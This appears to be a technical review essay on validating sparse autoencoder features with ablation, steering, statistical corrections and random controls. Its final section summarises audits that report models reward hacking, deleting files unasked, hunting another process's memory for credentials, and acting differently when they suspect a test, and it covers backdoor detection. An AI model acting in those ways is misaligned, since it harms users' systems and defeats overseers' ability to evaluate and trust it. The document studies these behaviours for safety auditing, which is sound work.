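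Suppose an astronomy latent adds 3 to the logit for "orbit", and a later component makes up 80 percent of any shortfall. If a researcher ablates the latent, the later component restores 2.4 of the lost 3, so she measures a drop of only 0.6. If she also holds the later component at its value from the original run, she measures the full drop of 3. The smaller number is the change in output when the model can compensate, and the larger one is the latent's contribution on an ordinary run. She should report both, because holding later components fixed can create a combination of activations that the model never produces.

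She can also ablate several latents together, in case others carry the same information, as they probably did in the "keys" example. Hoang and colleagues did this in Gemma-2-2B with nine latents that were active on almost all prompts in a word-labelling task. Accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 percent, while ablating nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average. This shows that accuracy depends on the group, but not that it depends on each latent in the group.

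### Zero and mean ablation

Ablating a latent means replacing its value with another. Suppose an astronomy latent has the value 8 on astronomy sentences and 0 elsewhere. On an astronomy sentence, setting it to zero removes 8. Setting it to its average over ordinary text, of which perhaps 1 percent is about astronomy, removes 7.92. Setting it to its average over astronomy sentences removes nothing. Mean ablation tests whether the latent's variation within the text used to compute the average matters, so the result depends on the choice of text.

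Researchers face the same choice when they ablate attention heads. In May 2026, an independent researcher tested which heads in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B drive a latent that fires when a word is repeated. The latent seemed to be involved in induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts B after the next A. Setting the output of head 3 to zero reduced the latent's activation by 57 percent, but setting it to its average value raised the activation by 7 percent.

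The researcher preferred the mean-ablation result because a head's output is never exactly zero when the model runs normally. But the average came from the test prompts, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 sends the same signal for every repetition, the average preserves that signal and mean ablation can't detect its contribution. The disagreement between zero ablation and mean ablation therefore doesn't settle whether head 3 drives the latent. Replacing the head's output with its output on prompts without repetitions would be a better test.

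Another latent in the same experiment fell by about 30 percent when the researcher ablated head 6 by either method. That result depends less on the replacement value, but it also comes from one layer of one model.

### Averages over prompts

An average effect can come from a small group of prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a latent that seemed important for the two-name task across the whole dataset, but its activations showed that it was involved only in sentences where the repeated name came first. It also describes a steering vector for belief in gun rights whose average effect rose smoothly with steering strength, even though a sizeable share of examples moved the wrong way.

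Suppose steering raises the log odds of a behaviour by 2 on 70 percent of prompts and lowers them by 2 on the rest. The average change is $+0.8$, which looks like a modest but consistent effect. If the prompts were split evenly, the average would be zero and the feature would look irrelevant.

The post recommends reporting the variance with the mean. A high variance can mean that some prompts moved the wrong way, or that all of them moved the right way by different amounts. A histogram, or at least the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, would be more informative because it would distinguish these cases. Splitting prompts by a property chosen in advance, such as name order, can explain the variation. Trying many splits until one seems to explain it is likely to produce a chance finding.

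### Effects that change with context

Even if an ablation changes the model's output on every prompt, the changes may have little in common. Hoang and colleagues tested this by ablating a latent in up to 64 contexts and recording how the logits of all tokens changed in each. They scaled each vector of changes to length 1, then calculated the average cosine similarity between contexts and other measures of whether the effects shared a few directions.

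Of the 239 latents from tasks such as copying a word, applying an invented rule or translating from examples in the prompt, only 3 had effects in one consistent direction. Among latents from a task about which country a city is in, 10,632 had enough data, and 25 of these had effects in one consistent direction. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the type of autoencoder, had effects with some simpler structure, usually involving several dimensions.

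The low number in the first group makes sense because a latent that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one context and "car" in another. Its function could stay the same while its effect on the output changes with the context. A fixed steering vector would control that function poorly, but the inconsistent outputs don't make the latent unimportant. The nine latents in the word-labelling experiment came from this group.

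The test is also strict because it covers the entire vocabulary. Suppose ablation always lowers the astronomy words by the same amount, but this consistent part makes up only 20 percent of the squared length of the change. If the rest varies independently between contexts, the average cosine is 0.2. The latent could still be useful to someone who only wants to reduce the use of astronomy words. Researchers should therefore measure consistency on the outputs they care about as well as on all tokens.

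### Large effects that are not specific

A latent can reliably affect the target concept and still be the wrong latent. Suppose our researcher ablates two latents and measures the drop in the average logit of each subject's words. Ablating the textbook latent lowers the average by 2.0 for astronomy words and by 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.8 for words from chemistry, geology, law and medicine. Ablating the astronomy latent lowers it by only 0.5 for astronomy words and by 0.05 for words from each other subject. The table also includes six everyday topics that she adds, such as cooking. Ablating the textbook latent doesn't affect their words, and ablating the astronomy latent lowers their average logit by 0.05.

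| Measure | Textbook latent | Astronomy latent |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on astronomy words | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Specificity, four other subjects | 1.1 | 10 |
| Specificity, with six everyday topics added | 2.8 | 10 |
| Target effect divided by the sum of other effects, four subjects | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| The same, with six everyday topics added | 0.28 | 1.0 |

The textbook latent has four times the effect on astronomy but almost no specificity among academic subjects. Adding unrelated topics to the comparison raises its specificity to 2.8, even though its effects are unchanged, because it has no effect on those topics and they lower the average side effect. The choice of comparison concepts can therefore hide poor specificity. Dividing by the sum of the side effects instead of their average avoids this problem, but the score then falls as small side effects add up over more concepts. Reporting the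 largest side effect would help in both cases.

In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found that steering a feature could have side effects on behaviour that one would not expect from the contexts that activate it, according to Hoang and colleagues.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared correlational and causal measures of selectivity. They generated sentences from a grammar that controlled voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then examined autoencoder latents in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By correlational measures, most latents were sensitive to only one of these properties, though each property was spread over many latents.

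For the causal test, they chose the latent with the largest gradient-based attribution for each value of a property, such as "positive" or "science". They set each latent to five times its maximum activation and used probes at the final layer to measure the effect on every value. Their selectivity score divides the target effect by the sum of the effects on the other properties. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of 12 settings, so the side effects typically added up to more than three times the target effect.

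This score makes the intervention look worse than the report's measure of specificity would. The four properties have 11 values, of which seven to nine belong to properties other than the target. If the sum includes all of them, a selectivity of 0.3 corresponds to a specificity of 2.1 to 2.7. The target still responds more than a typical other value, but the side effects are too large to call the intervention selective. Some of these side effects may come from steering at five times the maximum activation, well outside the normal range. The test also measures probe readings rather than the text the model writes.

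Mueller and colleagues found that the combined effect of steering with two latents was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.93 to 1.00). They interpret this as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces. But if the probe readings respond roughly linearly to steering, the effects would add up even if both latents pushed in the same direction. Additivity makes combined interventions easier to predict, but it doesn't show that the latents act on separate subspaces.

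### Predicting side effects

Testing every latent for side effects takes a lot of compute, so Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them without intervening. The predictors included how closely a latent's decoder vector resembles its neighbours, how often the latent fires with others, and how strongly its decoder vector directly affects the logits. One reason to expect these to help is that, to first order, steering by $\varepsilon d_j$, where $d_j$ is the decoder vector, changes a later latent by $\varepsilon\,g_k^\top d_j$, where $g_k$ is that later latent's gradient. A decoder vector that overlaps with many such gradients will therefore disturb many later latents.

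Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and trained a regression to predict two outcomes, stability and collateral. Stability is the average absolute cosine between the effect in each context and the mean effect. Collateral is the number of later latents that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. The table compares unseen latents that the regression ranked as clean with those it ranked as messy, both tested on new text.

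| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

GPT-2 small was the only model in which both measures improved significantly. Stability improved in Pythia, and collateral improved in Llama and very slightly in Gemma. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another.

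The collateral measure counts every later latent that changes, including those that belong to the target concept. An astronomy latent that activates later latents for planets, stars and telescopes would appear to have many side effects even if it affected nothing else. The predictions could help a researcher decide which latents to test first, but they can't replace testing specificity on the outputs she cares about.

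### False positives and false negatives

Most of these problems can produce either kind of error, depending on the set-up.

| Problem | How a wrong feature can look right | How a right feature can look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards large effects | The direction activates an unused pathway | Cancelling signals make the whole activation look unimportant in comparison |
| Activations outside the normal range | Extreme values trigger unusual computations | Strong steering damages the text before the concept appears |
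| Compensation | A later component reacts to the ablation, and its reaction looks like the feature's own effect | Later layers restore what the ablation removed |
| Choice of replacement value | Zero is an unnatural value and disrupts later layers | The average still contains the concept |
| Averaging over prompts | A few prompts supply the whole effect | Opposite effects cancel |
| Choice of comparison concepts | Unrelated concepts dilute the side effects | Close relatives of the target count as side effects |

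Unused pathways and extreme values mainly cause false positives in steering and learned patches, while compensation mainly causes false negatives in ablation. If steering works but ablation has no effect, the model may not normally use the direction, or it may use the direction but compensate for its loss.

Our researcher can check for compensation by ablating the feature again while holding later components at their original values. If the output now changes in the expected way, compensation is the more likely explanation. If it still doesn't change, she has little evidence that the model relied on the feature for that output on those prompts, even if steering with the feature works well.

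## Statistical checks against chance findings

Our researcher usually finds a candidate latent by searching a whole dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will look convincing by chance, even if none has anything to do with astronomy.

### Searching 24,576 latents

Suppose a researcher tests every latent in Bloom's GPT-2 dictionary for higher activity on astronomy sentences than on others, and keeps those with a p-value below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the latent were unrelated to the label. If no latent were related, about $24{,}576 \times 0.01 \approx 246$ would still pass. Correlations between latents don't change this expected number, but they make latents more likely to pass together by chance. The researcher might then mistake agreement among several latents for confirmation.

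The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 24,576 tests, a threshold of $0.05/24{,}576$, or about two in a million, keeps the probability of even one chance match below 5 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false matches among the accepted latents to a level $q$ that the researcher chooses. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $qk/m$, and accepts the latents with the $k$ smallest p-values. The researcher can also split the prompts, search for matches on one half, and confirm them on the other.

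The table compares these options, assuming that 20 latents really respond to astronomy, each by an average of five standard errors when she uses all her prompts.

| Procedure | Expected chance matches | Real latents found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% threshold | 246 | 20 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.05 | 13 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, $q = 10\%$ | 2 | 18 |
| Search on half, confirm on half, 1% each | 2.5 | 16 |

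Splitting the data finds fewer real latents than Benjamini–Hochberg because each step uses only half the prompts. But the second half gives her an unbiased estimate of the effect. The latent that ranks first in a search usually does so partly by luck, so its measured difference is too large on the prompts used to select it. She can also take the second half from different sources, which might expose the textbook latent. Correcting for chance would not rule out that latent, because it really is more active on her astronomy sentences.

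Sixteen prompts are too few to rule out chance findings among 24,576 latents. If a latent takes 16 distinct values at random, the probability that the eight highest all fall on the eight astronomy sentences is 1 in 12,870, so about two latents would separate the groups perfectly by luck. No result could meet the Bonferroni threshold without at least 11 sentences per group. Sparse latents produce fewer chance matches, because a latent that fires on five or fewer of the 16 prompts can't reach even the 1 percent threshold in a rank test.

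### Knockoffs

If two latents both fire on praise, both will pass a separate test for positive sentiment, even if the second adds nothing to the first. The knockoff method tests each latent given the others. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to 4,096 movie-review sentences and a dictionary for Pythia-70M, in four steps:

1. Generate a fake copy, or knockoff, of every latent. The copies must have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the procedure never sees the labels.
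2. Fit one logistic regression to the originals and copies together, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
3. Subtract the size of each copy's weight from the size of its original's weight, $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies the condition below, and select every latent with $W_j \ge t$.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

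A latent that adds nothing is equally likely to score above or below its copy, so the number of latents below $-t$ estimates how many useless ones lie above $t$.

With $q = 0.1$, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 latents at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored below $-0.158$. The method limits false selections, not missed ones, and it can reject a latent that tracks sentiment if another latent carries the same information. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent of the latents are noise therefore doesn't follow. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative scores as misleading patterns, but under the method's logic such scores are due to chance.

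The guarantee holds only on average over many repetitions, so more than 10 percent of these 129 could be false. It also requires copies with the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, which almost never produces an exact zero, although sparse latents are exactly zero much of the time. He also kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents so that he could estimate the correlations reliably. This would probably exclude a latent for a rare subject such as astronomy.

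The rule has another drawback for narrow concepts. The numerator is at least 1, so with $q = 0.1$ the method selects at least ten latents or none. If only three latents respond to astronomy, the method can't select only those three.

Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected latents are associated with sentiment but may not affect the model's output. The method also doesn't remove confounds. If the positive reviews were longer, a latent for length could pass the check because its association with sentiment would be real in that dataset.

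### Checking ablation results as they arrive

Causal experiments can also produce chance findings if a researcher keeps adding data until the result is significant. She might ablate a latent on 100 prompts, check the p-value, and add another 100 prompts whenever it is above 0.05. Each check increases the risk of a false positive. If she continues indefinitely, an ordinary significance test will eventually give a significant result even for a latent that has no effect.

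Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average effect with a stated probability, however often she looks. One version works like a series of bets. For a score $y_t$ between 0 and 1 and a proposed average $m$, she starts with one unit of capital and updates it after each prompt:

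$$K_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t(y_t - m)\bigr).$$

She chooses the bet $\lambda_t$ using only earlier results. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that her capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore rule out $m$ at the 5 percent level as soon as her capital reaches 20.

Asiaee tested this on the two-name task in GPT-2 small. Copying the outputs of 13 attention heads from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt restored 97 percent of the model's preference for the right name. The betting method needed 102 prompt pairs to establish that the average recovery was at least 90 percent. A simpler confidence sequence that doesn't adjust for how much the scores vary needed 1,875 pairs.

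Searching across latents still requires a correction for multiple testing. With 24,576 latents, Bonferroni raises the required capital from 20 to about 490,000. Capital grows roughly exponentially with the number of prompts when $m$ is wrong, so reaching the higher threshold takes only about 4.4 times as many prompts per latent.

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* combines a running measure of evidence of this kind with a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the latents depend on one another. This matters because ablations on the same prompts give related results. To accept $k$ of $K$ latents at level $\alpha$, each must have evidence of at least $K/(\alpha k)$. On the two-name task, Khera accepted six of 89 candidates at the 5 percent level, so each had evidence of at least 297. Published interpretations of five of the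 six fit the task.

Gaussian knockoffs found none of the 89 latents. This is weak evidence against knockoffs, because they test association, while Khera's method tests the effect of ablation. The evidence is weaker still if Khera used Enkhbayar's selection rule at 5 percent, because the knockoffs then had to return either at least 20 latents or none.

Corrections for chance don't deal with overlapping latents. If a treatment changes one concept and ten latents partly respond to that concept, all ten will pass even a strict test given enough data. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to look for unexpected effects in randomised trials, treats this as a separate problem and proposes a recursive search to address it.

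Valid statistics also can't make up for a poorly chosen measure. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a compressed image classifier agreed with the original 99 percent of the time when he swapped a tenth of its internal values between images, but only 69 percent of the time when he swapped half. A confidence interval therefore means little unless the researcher states which interventions it covers.

### Matched controls

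Researchers can judge whether an effect is specific to a latent only if they know what comparable latents would do. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests this in four dictionaries for small Pythia models, using separate texts to train each dictionary, label its latents and ablate them. A latent's label was the word that most disproportionately came next when the latent was active. Ablating the latent supported the label if it damaged predictions of that word significantly more than other predictions.

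In the ablation test, 45 percent of 405 strongly associated latents passed. The researchers also tested control latents on the same words. These fired about as often and as strongly but had other labels, and only 0.5 percent passed. But the controls had little chance of passing, because ablating a latent associated with another word should do more damage where that word comes next, which counts against it in this test. The 45 percent may also not apply to labels for subjects such as astronomy, because the labels tested were single words that the model was about to predict.

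Some of the remaining 55 percent are not labelling failures. The researchers checked the test's sensitivity by ablating directions that, according to the gradient, should affect the chosen word. The test detected 90 percent of them in the two smaller-model dictionaries. In the other two dictionaries, these ablations often had the wrong relative effect, so negative results from those dictionaries are hard to interpret. Activating latents where they were normally inactive supported 65 percent of the labels.

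Such positive controls can also catch programming errors. Bal wrote 37 tests for the GPT-2 audit's code, including some that compare its output on tiny cases with answers worked out by hand. For example, a latent that never fires must have a fired fraction of exactly zero.

### Random directions

Steering studies often compare a concept direction with random vectors of the same length. This is a weak test because activations vary far more along some directions than along others. Suppose ten of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions contain half the variance. A vector drawn uniformly from all directions has on average only $10/768 = 1.3$ percent of its squared length in those ten, whereas the difference between two real activations has about half. A meaningless difference between two sets of texts could therefore have a larger effect than the random vector simply because it lies along directions in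 which activations normally vary.

The same problem affects cosine similarity. The earlier figure of 0.15 for the best chance match in the GPT-2 dictionary was calculated for vectors spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. If they all lay within the same 50 dimensions, it would be about 0.55, above Bal's threshold of 0.50.

Changing the baseline can overturn a conclusion. Earlier work found that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders disturbed GPT-2's predictions much more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that the autoencoders were missing something important. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* reports that the errors do not look unusually harmful when compared with a better random baseline. It also reports that decoder directions from sparser dictionaries affected the output more than those from denser ones.

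A more recent set of preliminary experiments used differences between activations on random web texts as a baseline. The researchers computed difference-in-means directions for English against Mandarin, Python against Haskell, and male against female, using 30 matched prompts per class. They then rotated the activations of new prompts towards each direction in an early layer of Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B or Qwen 3-1.7B, keeping the activations' length constant, and measured the change near the end of the model.

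Small rotations towards random directions had little effect, and most autoencoder directions behaved like random ones. Rotations towards the difference-in-means directions disturbed later layers at much smaller angles. In Qwen, the output began to change at roughly the angle where this disturbance appeared.

The paper presents this as evidence that autoencoders don't find the directions the model computes with. I think the comparison is uneven. Moving an English activation towards Mandarin brings it closer to activations that ordinary text produces, and changing the language affects almost every next word. A single latent may represent something much narrower. A fairer test would compare both kinds of direction for the same concept.

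### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a version of BERT with random weights. Many components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the 5 percent level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

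A correction for multiple tests should remove the individual correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and words such as "awful" reveal sentiment. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment, although the network has learned nothing about it. For this reason, the paper recommends comparing a result with the same analysis run on randomised networks. For probes, this comparison removed some apparent discoveries and made others much smaller.

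Automatic labels can score well even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled the latents, then used each label to predict where its latent fires. These predictions often scored similarly for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. Scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a word received fresh random numbers as its input vector.

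Latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to label. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A latent that fires on "telescope" could therefore pass our researcher's correlational tests even in a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. That would show that the tests hadn't detected anything the model learned, though the latent could still matter in the trained model, which may well use the word's identity.

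Researchers can also randomise the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues kept either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. Text classifiers using five latents from these dictionaries scored only 3 to 8 percent below those using five latents from fully trained ones.

### Replication across dictionaries

A latent that appears in only one dictionary might be an accident of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that dictionaries with 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their latents when they were trained with different random seeds but were otherwise identical. TopK dictionaries were less stable than those trained with a penalty on total activity. TopK was more stable in one comparison on the image model DINOv2 in *Beyond SAEs* (2026),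 where the average similarity between seeds was 0.88 for TopK and 0.75 for the standard design.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation that is compatible with real underlying features. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list. They then prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list still recovers the most common ones. If feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of texts, a dictionary of size $m$ recovers it when

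$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where the sum covers all features outside the $m$ most common and $C$ is a constant. The proof also requires the right sparsity, near-optimal training and features that don't always occur together. A second theorem allows hierarchies, and says that a large enough dictionary will fire correctly for both parent and child features.

Common features should reappear in larger dictionaries and in those trained on other data. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that each turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to size 131,072, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15 percent and usually about 1 percent.

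These results are evidence against the view that dictionaries are arbitrary, but they don't favor the theory over other explanations. The theorem doesn't specify $C$, so it doesn't predict 70 percent, and common patterns in the text could produce the same agreement without any fixed list of atoms. In one test, the latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries and recovered in the largest, which fits feature absorption well. However, this drop disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more latents at once, so excessive sparsity may have caused it.

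Latents with matching directions can still have different effects on a model's output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) paired latents from sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds on two image models, ablated each latent separately, and compared the changes in the output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the first change. Across three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs or used dictionaries with random decoder directions.

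The latents' contributions at the edited layer predicted nearly all these outcomes. If $c$ is the cosine between the decoder vectors, $\rho$ the cosine between the latents' activity across image patches, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the relative squared error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

With equal strengths and $c = 0.95$, the error is 0.20 if $\rho = 0.95$ but 0.67 if $\rho = 0.70$. The limit is 0.25, so the pair with $\rho = 0.70$ fails even though its decoder vectors are nearly parallel. Researchers checking replication should therefore compare when the latents fire as well as the directions of their decoder vectors.

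Even perfect replication doesn't show that the model uses a feature. Autoencoders learn to rebuild activations, so every seed can find a direction that varies with astronomy, whether or not any later layer uses it. The causally disconnected direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network is an example. Li's test also accepts latents whose ablation changes the output by as little as one ten-thousandth of its length. But a latent that fails to replicate may still matter in the dictionary that contains it. Another dictionary may split the same information among several latents, as probably happened with the latents for "the keys", or its limited list may have left out a rare feature.

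## Feature validation in audits of deployed models

AI companies run similar tests on the models they release, but the concepts they test for are harder to define than astronomy. An auditor may want to know whether a model is deceiving a user or suspects it is being tested. Nobody can observe that suspicion, so there are no reliable labels for it, and nobody can list every situation in which it might arise. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards such questions, including how to monitor misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

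Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and safety, describes several investigations of this kind. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity, and ran the experiments on earlier versions of it. The researchers used latents from a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, and vectors computed from contrasting texts.

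### Screening training transcripts

The researchers used latents to search transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. To find latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming how a task is scored), they used automatically generated pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. They flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation on it reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers dropped groups in which the audited model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and read the most worrying of the rest. In one, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the audited model searched the file system for the criteria for its score.

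Even a latent unrelated to deception would flag about one transcript in a hundred under this rule, so a flag by itself is weak evidence. Evidence that the model had done something wrong came from reading the transcript. Anthropic presents a few examples out of many, which show that latents can lead auditors to real problems but not how many problems they miss. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help estimate that number.

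### Emotions before destructive actions

Anthropic also investigated why the model sometimes took destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. The researchers cut real transcripts just before such an action and steered the model as it continued them. They computed emotion vectors from stories about characters feeling each emotion, and persona vectors from the outputs of models told to play characters with particular traits.

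Steering with vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering with vectors for frustration and paranoia, and for traits such as "cautious", had the opposite effect. Unsteered transcripts followed the same pattern, with positive-emotion vectors more active before destructive actions than before harmless replies in similar sessions.

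Anthropic describes no random-vector control for this experiment, but opposite emotions had opposite effects, so general damage from steering is an unlikely explanation. The agreement between the causal and correlational results is less reassuring because both tests used the same vectors and share any flaw in them. Stories about peaceful characters probably contain fewer setbacks than stories about frustrated ones. If the "peaceful" vector partly represents the absence of problems, it could make the model less careful without representing calm. The researchers also picked these groups from a larger panel because their effects were reliable, which may have inflated the measured effects.

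### One latent with opposite effects

Results for a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" show why researchers should test more than one steering strength. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched another process's memory for them. Steering towards the latent made this search less common because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. Steering away from the latent also made the search less common, but the model then used ordinary methods instead. On some other transcripts, moderate steering towards such a latent increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it.

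Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it, so weak steering would promote the action while strong steering would trigger a refusal. As evidence, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to this latent all represent negative, agitated emotions. But the highest cosine similarities were only 0.13, and negative emotion vectors probably resemble one another, so the ten matches aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

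Common summaries of causal effects would miss this latent. Suppose the model searches for credentials in 80 percent of unsteered runs and in 40 percent of runs steered in either direction. The difference between the rates under positive and negative steering, which Anthropic used for the emotion vectors, is then zero. If the rate peaks at the unsteered activation, the gradient there is also zero. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a more extreme example, a single vector that steers a different task at each of four strengths.

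### Causal effects that changed during post-training

To find out what post-training had changed, Anthropic took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them just before the misbehaviour, and had the pretrained and final models each continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often than the pretrained model, but its deception and destructive actions were modestly less common.

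The researchers tried to trace these changes to particular latents and mostly failed. Anthropic reports that a latent's effect on the model's behaviour "often changed over the course of post-training". A rise or fall in a latent's activation therefore couldn't by itself explain a change in behaviour. The researchers also found no clear correlation between a latent's steering effect and the change in its activation.

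To first order, a latent's contribution to the output is its activation times the output's response per unit of activation. Suppose the activation rises from 4 to 5 during training, while the response changes from $+0.2$ to $-0.1$. The contribution falls from $+0.8$ to $-0.5$. An auditor who knew only the original response and the new activation would predict more of the behaviour, although the latent now reduces it.

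Anthropic does not report how many latents changed or by how much. Some of the change could also come from the dictionary, which the researchers trained on a single snapshot from post-training and which may describe other versions less accurately. In either case, a causal test on one version of a model is weak evidence about the next, so auditors need to repeat it after further training. In some cases the researchers had more success searching the training data for key phrases, which led them to examples that had directly rewarded the unwanted behaviour.

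Selection also biases the comparison of behaviour, because the researchers chose transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved. This favours finding more misbehaviour in that model than in the pretrained one, so the increases in cheating and overeagerness may be overstated.

### Does the model suspect a test?

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. To detect this, Anthropic computed a difference-in-means vector from pairs of synthetic prompts. One prompt in each pair described a situation as a test, and the other described the same situation without calling it a test. Anthropic also used a second model to turn activations into sentences, then searched the sentences for signs that the first model suspected a test. This search and a search of the first model's own output together found such signs in 7.6 percent of turns in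 automated safety tests, compared with about 0.3 percent in ordinary coding sessions.

The vector's readings were noisy and only weakly correlated with the sentences. Anthropic has more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged, and describes four of them. For these, the vector's reading had to be in the top 5 percent. Even if the two methods were unrelated, up to about four turns in every thousand would meet both conditions by chance, so four chosen examples are weak evidence about whether the methods detect the same thing.

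For the causal test, the researchers used three vectors derived from prompts about recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when unobserved. They subtracted each vector during the safety tests. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping users with harmful requests. Control vectors had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect.

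Anthropic made the controls from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These controls are better than random directions because they lie where activations normally vary, but they don't rule out an effect from related concepts. Prompts about an agent that recognises a test probably also contain more general suspicion. Removing suspicion could make a model more willing to help with misuse, whether or not it had recognised the test. Pairs about an agent that suspects fraud would be a closer control.

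A simple random control can overturn an expected result. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from questions Anthropic had published for detecting such backdoors, but this direction worked no better than random ones.

### Activations described in words

The sentences about Mythos Preview came from an early version of a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. A natural language autoencoder uses text in place of latents. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$. Another, the reconstructor, turns $z$ back into an activation $\hat h(z)$. Training minimises the average of

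$$\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2 .$$

Both models start as copies of the audited model, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study. They first learn from summaries of the text that produced each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. The resulting autoencoders explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance. The objective does not require descriptions to be true, and many contained false statements about the text.

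The table shows how the researchers checked four descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6. The first two come from the audit before its release, and the other two from later experiments.

| Behaviour | What the descriptions suggested | Check by another method |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered an English message in Russian | It had inferred that the user's first language was Russian | The switch remained after "vodka" became "champagne", and the training data contained English translations paired with untranslated replies |
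| A faulty tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491 | It had already worked out 491 and relied on that | Gradient-based attribution gave the model's own answer more weight than the tool's |
| The model ended a couplet with "rabbit" | It had chosen the rhyme by the end of the first line | Steering from "rabbit" towards "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Asked for an odd number, the model gave an even one because the system prompt rewarded even numbers | It had registered the reward | Steering from "reward" towards "penalty" produced more odd numbers than a random vector did |

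For the steering checks, the researchers edited a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This avoids building a set of labelled prompts, but it relies on the reconstructor to produce the right direction.

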